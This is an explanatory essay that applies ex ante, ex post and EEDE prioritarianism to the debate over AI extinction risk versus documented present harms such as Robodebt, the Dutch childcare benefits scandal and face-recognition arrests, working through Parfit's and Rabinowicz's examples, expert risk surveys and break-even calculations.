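# Ex Ante and Ex Post Prioritarianism on AI Extinction Risk and Present AI Harms

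## What are prioritarians asked to compare in the dispute over AI risks?

Prioritarianism is the view in moral philosophy that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. It has two versions when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. Ex ante prioritarianism gives priority to people whose prospects are poor before the outcome is known, and ex post prioritarianism gives priority to people whose lives turn out badly. The difference bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people hold that governments and AI companies should treat the risk that AI kills everyone as one of their top concerns. Others hold that this neglects people whom AI systems are harming now, many of whom were already badly off. Philosophers have written a good deal about both versions, but apparently nobody has published a comparison of what they imply for this dispute, so the calculations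 below are new except where a source is cited.

### The dispute

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, released a one-sentence statement signed by leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that existing systems are "already causing much more concentrated harm", and that addressing those harms should come first because people can act on them now.

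The positions have changed little since then, but the audience is much larger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views, and millions of readers learned from the uproar that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, sometimes far higher. A week later Nate Soares (2026) argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that the threat is real and the warning signs call for immediate action.

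Branko Marcetic answered for the other side in the same month, writing in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here.* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe, since "we can already see the havoc it’s wreaking". An older remark by Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, comes closer to a moral principle. In an interview excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she listed people at risk today, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She objected to waiting for a threat that "also includes the most privileged person in the entire world", because waiting implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

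Part of this dispute is about facts, which prioritarianism cannot settle. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies but agrees that AI already does harm. Someone who accepts his estimate will find almost no extinction risk to weigh against present harms, however much priority she gives to the worse off.

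Another part of the dispute is what researchers call the Distraction Argument. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) states it, a focus on improbable, enormous risks takes talent, funding and attention from harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. The philosophical analysis in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that this claim is largely unsupported, because public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown and ethics organisations have kept their funding. That evidence is fairly weak. Steady funding is consistent with talk of extinction taking nothing away, but ethics organisations might have received more if nobody had talked about extinction. The evidence also predates the uproar of September 2026.

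Even if the distraction is mild, budgets are finite, and someone has to decide what to fund next. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers should take extinction seriously alongside fairness to historically disadvantaged groups, and that this requires working out how major risks "compare, combine and rank relative to one another". Prioritarianism offers a rule for doing that.

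### What goes on each side of the scale

Suppose a government has money for one of two programmes. It can repair a welfare agency's software, which will otherwise wrongly stop the payments of several thousand poor claimants. Or it can pay for safety research that slightly lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe in which everyone dies.

An *outcome* is one complete way things may turn out, including each person's level of well-being. In one outcome, nobody dies and the claimants keep their payments; in another, nobody dies but they lose their payments; in a third, everyone dies. A *prospect* is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. When the future is uncertain, a choice can deliver only a prospect. If the government repairs the software, the claimants will almost certainly keep their payments, and the chance of catastrophe will stay the same. If it funds the research, they will almost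 certainly lose their payments, but the chance of catastrophe will fall a little.

The software failure is a *concentrated harm*, a severe harm that is certain or nearly certain to affect a limited group. The catastrophe is a *diffuse risk*, a small probability of grave harm to each of very many people. The government has to weigh how much its own money would change that probability. The change may well be small even if the total risk is 10 or 20 per cent, as researchers have suggested, because no single programme is likely to remove a risk of that size altogether.

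To compare extinction risk with present AI harms, prioritarians need a common measure. They usually use *lifetime well-being*, which is how well a person's whole life goes, and which can be counted simply in years of good life. Someone who dies at 30 after a good life has about 30, while someone who lives to 80 but spends five years in misery has about 75. This measure is crude, but it lets prioritarians compare death with lesser harms. Critics of AI may object that it misses what is wrong with discrimination or surveillance, which can insult a person without measurably shortening or spoiling her life.

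Comparing whole lives also has a result that people who prioritize present victims may not expect. A rich graduate who dies at 25 is worse off over their lifetime than a poor pensioner who has had 60 decent years. People in disadvantaged groups are more likely to have low lifetime well-being, but not all of them do.

### Nagel's two children

The standard introduction to prioritarianism is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a family deciding where to live. Nagel imagined having one healthy child and one with a serious medical condition. Moving to the suburbs would suit the healthy child, while moving to the city would bring the sick child within reach of treatment. Derek Parfit's 1991 Lindley Lecture, which drew philosophers to prioritarianism, added numbers to the case. In the city, the healthy child has 20 units of well-being and the sick child has 10. In the suburbs, they have 25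 and 9.

Utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being, so they choose the suburb, 34 against 30. Many people still feel some pull towards the city. Parfit explained this pull with the Priority View: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." He distinguished this view from a concern for equality. People at high altitude would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian cares about how badly off the sick child is, not about the gap between the children. A prioritarian therefore has the same reason to regret a life that ends at 30 whether everyone else dies too, as in extinction, or lives to 90.

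The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) turns the idea into arithmetic. Take each person's lifetime well-being w, convert it into moral value with a function g, and add up the results:

value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

The *priority function* g always increases with well-being, so more well-being is always better, but it increases at a diminishing rate. An extra year therefore adds more value at 10 years than at 20. Transferring five years from a better-off person to a worse-off one improves the outcome, provided the recipient does not end up better off than the other person, whereas a utilitarian is indifferent to the transfer.

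That definition covers a whole family of views, because many functions have the required shape. Economists often use one that takes its name from Anthony Atkinson, who studied the measurement of inequality:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with g(w) = ln w when γ = 1

Here γ (gamma), the *priority parameter*, sets how strongly the function favours the worse off. At γ = 0 the function is w, and the view is utilitarianism. When γ is higher, the value of a small gain at level w is proportional to 1/w^γ. A small gain to someone at level 10 is therefore worth twice as much as the same gain to someone at level 20 when γ = 1, and four times as much when γ = 2.

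Applied to Parfit's numbers, the function gives these scores (scores within a row are comparable; scores from different rows are not):

| γ | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| 1 | 5.298 | 5.416 | Suburb |
| 2 | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |

At γ = 1, a prioritarian still moves to the suburb. The sick child's gain from the city gets extra weight, but not enough to outweigh the healthy child's gain from the suburb, which is five times as large (5 units against 1). The choice switches to the city at about γ = 1.88, and at γ = 2 the city is slightly better. Being a prioritarian therefore does not by itself commit someone to helping the sick child, or to helping the present victims of AI. A prioritarian must also specify how much priority to give the worse off, and philosophers have not agreed on a figure.

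The ranking also depends on where zero is set. If we add ten units to each child's number in both places, the choice is between (30, 20) and (35, 19), and the suburb now comes out ahead at γ = 2. Doubling every number would not change the ranking, because the Atkinson function responds to proportions, but adding a constant changes the proportions. Years of good life have a natural zero, a life with no good years, which is a reason to use them here. When γ is 1 or more, the value of a life also falls without limit as its good years approach zero, which gives deaths in infancy enormous weight.

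### Why priority seems to favour present victims, and why numbers still count

Critics of the extinction focus often object to expected-value reasoning, in which one multiplies the size of a harm by its probability and acts on the product. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. In both cases, a large enough harm outweighs other concerns at any probability above zero. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper by Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), goes further. It argues that longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, rely on a method that can never treat present harms as comparably important: "one framework is designed to override the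 other".

Someone who shares these complaints has reason to find prioritarianism promising. The people Whittaker names tend to start with less, so harm to them weighs more. Prioritarianism also treats a certain, large loss to one person as worse than the same number of years lost in small amounts by many people who start at the same level. Suppose that one person loses 30 of her 60 good years, or that 30 people with 60 good years lose one year each. The utilitarian total is the same. But the single large loss is about 1.4 times as bad as the 30 small ones at γ = 1, and nearly twice as bad at γ = 2, because each further year is lost from a lower level.

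But prioritarians still add up losses across people, so enough small losses can outweigh a large one. Suppose an AI system cuts one person's life from 40 good years to 30, while other people, who would each have had 80 good years, lose a tenth of a year each. For a utilitarian, 100 of the small losses equal the large one. For a prioritarian, it takes about 230 at γ = 1 and about 530 at γ = 2, still far fewer than the more than eight billion people whom extinction threatens.

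Unlike prioritarianism, leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person. It compares outcomes by that person's position and looks at the next worst-off only to break ties. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a pill can either stop one patient's intermittent headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure a group of a serious chronic illness. The one patient has the chronic illness too, so he is slightly worse off than the rest, and under leximin he gets the pill even if the group numbers thousands. Few people accept that. Those who want present victims of AI harms to take priority regardless of numbers would have to accept something like it or stop using this kind of calculation to decide.

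Loi and colleagues depart from prioritarianism by holding that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. A prioritarian ranking cannot include this idea because it depends only on how well people's lives go. A prioritarian may still accept rights as a separate limit on what anyone may do to bring about a better outcome. Loi and colleagues also object to summing over endless future generations, but that objection applies less to the present comparison, which can be limited to people now alive. Disadvantaged people then have something to lose on both sides, since the claimants who would lose their payments would also die in an extinction, with fewer good years behind them than most people.

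Each person in the crowd in the example above lost a tenth of a year for certain. A woman of 40 who can expect to reach 80, and who faces a 1 in 400 chance that AI kills everyone tomorrow, has the same expected loss, but she will actually lose either nothing or forty years. If priority attaches to prospects, she is a well-off person with 79.9 expected years, and her loss gets the same light weight as the small losses in the crowd. If priority attaches to outcomes, one of the outcomes to be weighed is that she dies at 40 and billions of others die at 5, 20 or 60. Prioritarians have to decide whether "worse off" refers to prospects or outcomes.

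## How do the two versions handle uncertain outcomes?

Ex ante and ex post prioritarians both average over possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and apply the priority function g, but they do these two steps in a different order.

Let a *state* be one way the uncertainty may resolve, such as "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe". Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and wᵢ(s) the well-being of person i in that state. Then:

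ex ante value = Σᵢ g( Σₛ p(s) · wᵢ(s) )

ex post value = Σₛ p(s) · Σᵢ g( wᵢ(s) )

An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's expected well-being, applies g to it, and adds across people. An ex post prioritarian applies g to each person's well-being in each state, adds across people to get the value of that state's outcome, and then averages those values over the states.

If nothing is uncertain, there is only one state, with probability 1, and both formulas reduce to g(w₁) + … + g(w_N), the rule for ranking outcomes. The two versions therefore agree about any choice whose results are certain. They also agree when γ = 0, the utilitarian case, because the order of adding and averaging then makes no difference.

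An ex ante prioritarian measures the badness of the 40-year-old woman's 1 in 400 chance of dying tomorrow as the drop in g from 80 to 79.9 years. An ex post prioritarian measures it as the drop in g from 80 to 40 years, multiplied by 1/400. The ex post figure is about 1.4 times the ex ante figure at γ = 1, and about twice the ex ante figure at γ = 2.

Both methods are for someone who has to choose without knowing what will happen, so "ex post" does not mean looking back after the event, as Adler and Sanchirico (2006) explain in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. They think "expected individual well-being" and "expected social welfare" would be better names for the ex ante and ex post methods. Some philosophers do judge choices by their actual results, a view called factualism, but a government that does not know which outcome it will get cannot apply it directly.

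### Carlie and Dave

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with two people, Carlie and Dave. In one prospect, a fair coin decides which of them gets a well-being of 80 and which gets 20. In the other, both get 50 for sure.

Carlie and Dave each expect 50 under either option, so an ex ante prioritarian is indifferent. An ex post prioritarian prefers the sure option at any γ above zero, because the coin toss leaves one of them with 20 however it lands. At γ = 1, the coin toss scores ln 80 + ln 20 = 7.38, and the sure option scores 2 ln 50 = 7.82.

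If the sure option drops to 45 years each, an ex ante prioritarian prefers the coin toss, because 50 expected years are better than 45 for both people. An ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 still prefers the sure option, and would at any amount above 40 years. With γ = 2, she would prefer it at any amount above 32 years.

Each version violates a principle that is hard to give up. Ex post prioritarianism violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that if one choice gives everyone a better prospect, that choice is better. The coin toss gives both Carlie and Dave a better prospect, but ex post prioritarianism ranks the sure option higher. Ex ante prioritarianism violates *state dominance*, the principle that if one choice has the better outcome however the uncertainty resolves, that choice is better. At γ = 1, two lives of 45 are a better outcome than one of 80 and one of 20, so the sure option has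 the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. Ex ante prioritarianism still ranks the coin toss higher.

No prioritarian rule can satisfy both principles, because the conflict depends only on how prioritarians rank outcomes. If someone thinks that 45 and 45 is better than 80 and 20, state dominance requires her to choose the sure option and ex ante Pareto requires her to choose the coin toss. Giving less priority to the worse off narrows the range of sure levels at which the principles conflict, but at γ = 0.1 they still conflict between about 49 and 50.

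How often the two versions disagree in practice depends on how much people's outcomes differ relative to the well-being they already have. Adler and Sanchirico imagine one policy that gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, at random, and another that gives each of them 400 for sure. If Janet and John start at the same level, an ex ante prioritarian always prefers the random policy, because it gives each of them 450 expected units. An ex post prioritarian at γ = 1 prefers the sure policy if that shared level is below 1,600 units and the random one if it is above.

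### A third version

A third version, *expected equally distributed equivalent* (EEDE) prioritarianism, replaces each outcome with a single number. This number is the level of well-being that would make the outcome just as good if everybody had it. In symbols, with g⁻¹ for the function that reverses g:

EEDE value = Σₛ p(s) · g⁻¹( (1/N) · Σᵢ g( wᵢ(s) ) )

At γ = 1, the outcome in which Carlie has 80 and Dave has 20 is as good as one in which both have 40. An EEDE prioritarian therefore scores the first outcome as 40, then averages the scores across states.

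To compare the three versions, we can ask what sure level, given to both people, each version would count as just as good as a given prospect. At γ = 1, the answers are:

| Prospect for Carlie and Dave | Ex ante | Ex post | EEDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each for sure | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 for Carlie and 20 for Dave, for sure | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Coin toss: one gets 80, the other 20 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
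| Coin toss: both get 80, or both get 20 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Only ex ante prioritarians think it better to toss a coin for the long life than to give it to Carlie, because they look at each person's chances and the coin gives Dave a chance. Ex post prioritarians consider how likely each person is to end up at each level of well-being, but not whether people end up there together, so they value the two coin tosses equally. EEDE prioritarians dislike inequality within an outcome but are neutral about a risk that everyone shares equally. Extinction comes close to such a risk, although someone who dies at 5 and someone who dies at 70 on the same day have had very different lives.

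Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, uses EEDE to answer an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. In Ord's case, two people face a choice between a coin toss that gives both of them a well-being of 4 or both of them 100, and a sure outcome in which one has 36 and the other 49. The toss gives each person a higher expected well-being, 52, and guarantees equality. With a square-root priority function (γ = 0.5), an ex post prioritarian scores the toss at 12 and the sure outcome at 13, so she chooses less expected well-being for everyone and more inequality. An EEDE prioritarian scores the toss at 52 and the sure outcome at 42.25, so she chooses the toss.

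Alexandrie also points out that someone can rank outcomes as a prioritarian and follow expected utility theory without being an ex post prioritarian, though many writers have assumed otherwise. Expected utility theory only requires that she maximise the expectation of *some* number that ranks outcomes correctly, and both the prioritarian sum and the equally distributed equivalent do so. Choosing the sum requires a further reason, usually the idea that each person's life should count separately.

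### Four axioms

Philosophers compare the versions by asking which of four plausible axioms each one satisfies:

- **Expected utility:** Give each outcome a number that respects the ranking of outcomes, and rank prospects by the expectation of that number.
- **State dominance:** A prospect with a better outcome in every state is better.
- **Ex ante Pareto:** A prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is better, and two prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good.
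- **Separability:** People whose lives the choice is certain not to affect make no difference to which prospect is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives these results, on the assumption that expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for a person:

| | Expected utility | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarianism | No | No | Yes | Yes |
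| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EEDE prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Only when everyone has the same level in each state | No |
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separability matters in practice because a government that accepts it can ignore people its decision cannot affect, including the dead. Without separability, the government may have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before it can choose a safety policy.

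Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, rejects a rule very close to EEDE for this reason, using Robinson Crusoe as his example. Suppose that Robinson, alone on his island, can have 50 for sure or toss a coin for 90 on heads and 20 on tails. The toss has an expectation of 55, so an EEDE prioritarian recommends it. If Friday is also there and will have 50 either way, the toss scores about 49.4 at γ = 1 and the sure option scores 50, so the EEDE prioritarian recommends the sure option. If Friday will instead have 80 on heads and 20 on tails, the recommendation changes back to the toss. These changes occur even though Robinson's choice never affects Friday. Ex ante prioritarians recommend the toss in all three cases, and ex post prioritarians at γ = 1 recommend the sure option in all three.

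### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians can satisfy all four axioms, but prioritarians cannot. The explanation goes back to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which Rabinowicz presents in a later form by the philosopher John Broome. Broome's version assumes that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person and the ranking by how good they are overall both follow expected utility theory, and that the overall ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto. It follows that the overall utility of a prospect must be a sum of individual utilities.

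Ex ante Pareto implies that overall utility depends only on each person's expected utility. Under expected utility theory, the utility of a fifty-fifty mixture of two prospects is exactly halfway between their utilities, both for each person and overall. A function that always turns halfway points into halfway points is linear, so overall utity must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Making the weights equal requires the further assumption that everyone counts the same.

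Carlie and Dave's case shows the same thing on a small scale. If well-being of 80 for Carlie and 20 for Dave is as good as the reverse, expected utility theory implies that a coin toss between those outcomes is as good as either one. The toss gives each person an expected well-being of 50, so ex ante Pareto implies that it is as good as 50 each for certain. So 80 and 20 must be as good as 50 each, which utilitarians accept and prioritarians deny.

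Egalitarians have this problem too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, anyone who thinks that transfers from better-off to worse-off people improve an outcome has to give up either state dominance or ex ante Pareto. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every rule that gives some weight to equality, when applied ex post, conflicts with ex ante Pareto in some cases. An egalitarian therefore cannot use ex ante Pareto to show that her view is better than ex post prioritarianism.

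Rabinowicz keeps the Pareto principle for outcomes but drops it for prospects, so a prospect can be better for everyone and still be morally worse. Suppose two people can each have 10 for sure, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 16 and which gets 5. The toss is better for each of them, with an expectation of 10.5. A prioritarian may still think it worse overall, because however the coin lands, one person's loss from 10 to 5 matters more morally than the other's gain from 10 to 16. In Rabinowicz's view, priority weights express moral concern for people who end up badly off. They don't affect how good a gamble is *for* someone, because the person who might lose is also the person who might win.

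The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested to Rabinowicz that prioritarians should instead keep ex ante Pareto and give up state dominance. Rabinowicz found this too radical. But he accepts that his own position has an uncomfortable consequence. Even if Robinson is alone, morality may favour the safe option over a gamble that is better for him.

His position also requires a firm distinction between outcomes and prospects. Suppose an analyst records a welfare claimant as living 50 good years, when the claimant actually has an even chance of 80 or 20. An ex ante prioritarian values this at 50 years either way. An ex post prioritarian at γ = 1 should value the prospect at 40 sure years, so she overvalues it if she treats the recorded 50 as a settled outcome. Rabinowicz therefore says that outcomes have to be complete possible worlds, in which every question of fact has an answer. No government can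 list those, so real ex post calculations will always be approximate and will tend to miss whatever risk the analyst has averaged away.

### The Bernoulli assumption

Almost everything so far is based on *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, the assumption that a prospect is as good for a person as its expected well-being. It implies that an even chance of 80 or 20 good years is as good for Carlie as 50 good years for sure. Many people would take the 50, and they are not obviously mistaken about their own good.

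If we drop the assumption, we need another measure of how good a prospect is for Carlie. Suppose it is the expected value of h, a logarithmic function of her well-being. The coin toss is then worth only 40 sure years to her, and the same to Dave, so 45 years for sure is a better prospect for each of them. An ex post prioritarian at γ = 1, who also uses a logarithm, now also ranks the sure 45 years higher, and the conflict with ex ante Pareto disappears. In general, ex post prioritarianism satisfies all four axioms if h and g are the same function. Utilitarians who add up expected years then violate ex ante Pareto instead.

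This rescue works only if the ex post prioritarian's γ exactly matches h. If h is still a logarithm but she uses γ = 2, she prefers a certain 35 years for each person to the toss, although the toss is worth 40 to each of them, so she violates ex ante Pareto again. Dropping Bernoulli's hypothesis also makes things worse for EEDE prioritarians. They remain neutral about risks that everyone shares, even if those risks are bad for each person, so they now violate ex ante Pareto in the one kind of case where they had satisfied it.

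Rabinowicz keeps Bernoulli's hypothesis because it lets prioritarians measure a person's well-being from the ranking of risky prospects for that person. Without it they would need another measure, perhaps one based on judgements about which of two gains is larger. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy points out that the two kinds of measure may differ, and cites evidence that they do when researchers measure people's preferences. Early prioritarians did not mention risk and seem to have had gain-based measures in mind, while more recent ones have mostly adopted the risk-based measure without comment. McCarthy doubts that intuitions about giving "a unit" of well-being to the worse off can be reliable if it is unclear which unit is meant.

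### Is ex post prioritarianism just utilitarianism?

If h and g are the same, ex post prioritarians add up numbers that measure how good each prospect is for each person, as utilitarians do. McCarthy (2008) argued in *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II* that ex post prioritarianism was probably never a genuine alternative to utilitarianism, and *The Priority View* develops the objection.

An ex post prioritarian who measures well-being in years and uses a logarithm for g ranks every prospect the same way as a utilitarian who thinks that a prospect's goodness for a person is the expected logarithm of her years. For any ranking that a prioritarian can defend, a utilitarian can defend the same ranking with a different account of what is good for people.

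McCarthy thinks the utilitarian account is better because it is simpler. In a world with one person, the utilitarian needs only one ranking, since whatever is better for that person is better overall. The prioritarian needs two, one of what is better for the person and one of what is better overall, and the first does little to constrain the second. McCarthy also finds it hard to understand what a prioritarian means by saying that a prospect is better for the only person who exists but worse overall. He does not claim that prioritarians contradict themselves. He proposes that philosophers treat the two rankings as the same by convention, much as scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the facts equally well.

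The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar argument by Broome. One can always turn prioritarianism into utilitarianism by relabelling g(w) as "well-being", but a measure of well-being should be plausible on its own, not chosen to fit a moral ranking. If well-being were the logarithm of good years, going from 5 good years to 10 would benefit a person as much as going from 40 to 80. A prioritarian can reasonably say that the second gain is eight times as large for the person who gets it, but that the two gains matter equally. Rabinowicz reports that Broome later accepted that it makes sense to distinguish an amount of good from how much that amount counts. McCarthy replies that the distinction must also be worth the complexity it adds.

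The prioritarian reply works well for sure outcomes, where years of good life provide a measure that does not depend on anyone's moral view. It works less well for gambles, because a count of years does not measure how good a *chance* of 80 years is for someone. An ex post prioritarian needs independent grounds for an answer, such as Bernoulli's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, some of what she calls priority for the worse off may be ordinary caution on each person's behalf.

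The objection does not apply to ex ante prioritarians, who rank a lone person's prospects by her expected well-being. McCarthy objects to their name because he regards the ex ante view as a form of egalitarianism about people's prospects. He believes he introduced the terms "ex ante prioritarianism" and "ex post prioritarianism" himself, and now thinks this was a serious mistake.

McCarthy's objection changes the interpretation of the ex post formula but not the scores it gives to AI risks, which are the same whether the person using it calls herself a prioritarian or a utilitarian. If McCarthy is right, though, the formula doesn't conflict with ex ante Pareto, because its rankings reflect a view about which prospects are better for people rather than a refusal to give them better prospects.

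## What do current estimates of the two harms imply?

The *break-even number* is how many certain victims of a concentrated harm together carry the same moral weight as a given diffuse risk. To calculate it for AI, a prioritarian needs estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, how much a policy would lower that likelihood, and how many people AI systems harm now and how badly. Surveys give some idea of the likelihood, and inquiries and courts have counted some of the victims. Almost nobody has measured how much a particular policy would lower the risk, although this estimate matters most.

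### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

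In the next round the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The low response rate could also bias the result, perhaps upwards if worried researchers were more willing to answer.

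When the same researchers were asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, but only 46 per cent were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers are compatible with a median of 10 per cent, because someone can think that extinction is unlikely and still give it a probability high enough to dominate a calculation.

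The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. In spring 2026 the median expert gave 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, according to a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. The median superforecaster gave 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent for the same years. Both groups roughly doubled their figures when they assumed rapid AI progress.

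These questions are about different events, and a prioritarian should not treat all of them as extinction. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity does about a tenth as much harm to people now alive as one that kills everyone. In a tournament the Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that smaller scale by 2100 at 2.13 per cent, and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent. The AI Impacts question also includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive for decades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold, counting a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic. Its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 AI risks.

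Some current and former employees of AI companies give much higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50 per cent, with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving was one of twelve current and former laboratory employees interviewed by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade concedes that the sample is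 unrepresentative, since it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were likelier to agree.

At the other extreme, the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate with others that run up to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and cautions that people mean different things by "doom". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are in between. In March 2026 they put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, of which AI accounted for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

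More discussion may not bring sceptical and concerned forecasters closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a structured debate between the two groups, who were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. Neither moved much towards the other. Even learning the answer to one of the most informative short-term questions they identified would be expected to close only about one point of the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, which may explain some of the disagreement but does not show which side is right. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an answer in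 the range of 40 to 60 per cent before the talks began.

Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10 per cent, with far less spread than among human researchers. He thinks the models are probably repeating published surveys and other human writing, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

### How much can one policy change?

If the total risk is p and a policy removes a share r of it, the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × r. For example, a programme that removes one ten-thousandth of a 1 per cent risk lowers the probability by 1 in a million.

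Nobody can measure r by experiment. A research grant might lead to a technique that every company adopts, or to nothing. It might even raise the risk, if it helps companies build more capable systems or makes them overconfident. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures allow a rough estimate. If experts' estimates double under rapid progress, then moving the whole world from rapid to ordinary progress might lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from about 4 to about 2 per cent. No single programme can be expected to bring that about. A programme with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so would lower the risk by about 2 in a million on average, and the 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess.

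### What harms have inquiries and courts documented?

The best-documented harms of automated systems vary a good deal in how much AI had to do with them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took a welfare claimant's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and demanded money back if the result exceeded what the claimant had reported. People with irregular work received debts they did not owe. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, examined two suicides and was confident there had been others. As welfare claimants, many of the victims were already badly off. But the link to AI is weak, since a spreadsheet could have done the averaging. Most of the harm came from sending out demands automatically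 and leaving claimants to disprove them.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this process. Officials wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros because officials demanded the whole allowance back over small mistakes. Poorer families had more to repay because they received larger allowances. Much of the damage would have happened without the model, because officials also enforced a strict recovery policy and investigated whole groups of parents.

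Face recognition has a clearer causal role in some wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, after software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter on video. They held him for about 30 hours. The false match led to the arrest, but detectives also failed to check it. By early 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States, most of them of Black people. There may have been many more, since police do not always disclose that they used the software. Williams had a job and a family, and nothing suggests that his lifetime well-being was low, although he belongs to a group that is disadvantaged on average.

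The link to AI is strongest for fake sexual images, which are far harder to make without it. In 2024 a Spanish youth court convicted 15 schoolchildren of creating and sharing such images of about 20 girls in the town of Almendralejo. In February 2026 UNICEF announced that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had reported that somebody turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That figure is extrapolated from a survey, and not all of the children were poor.

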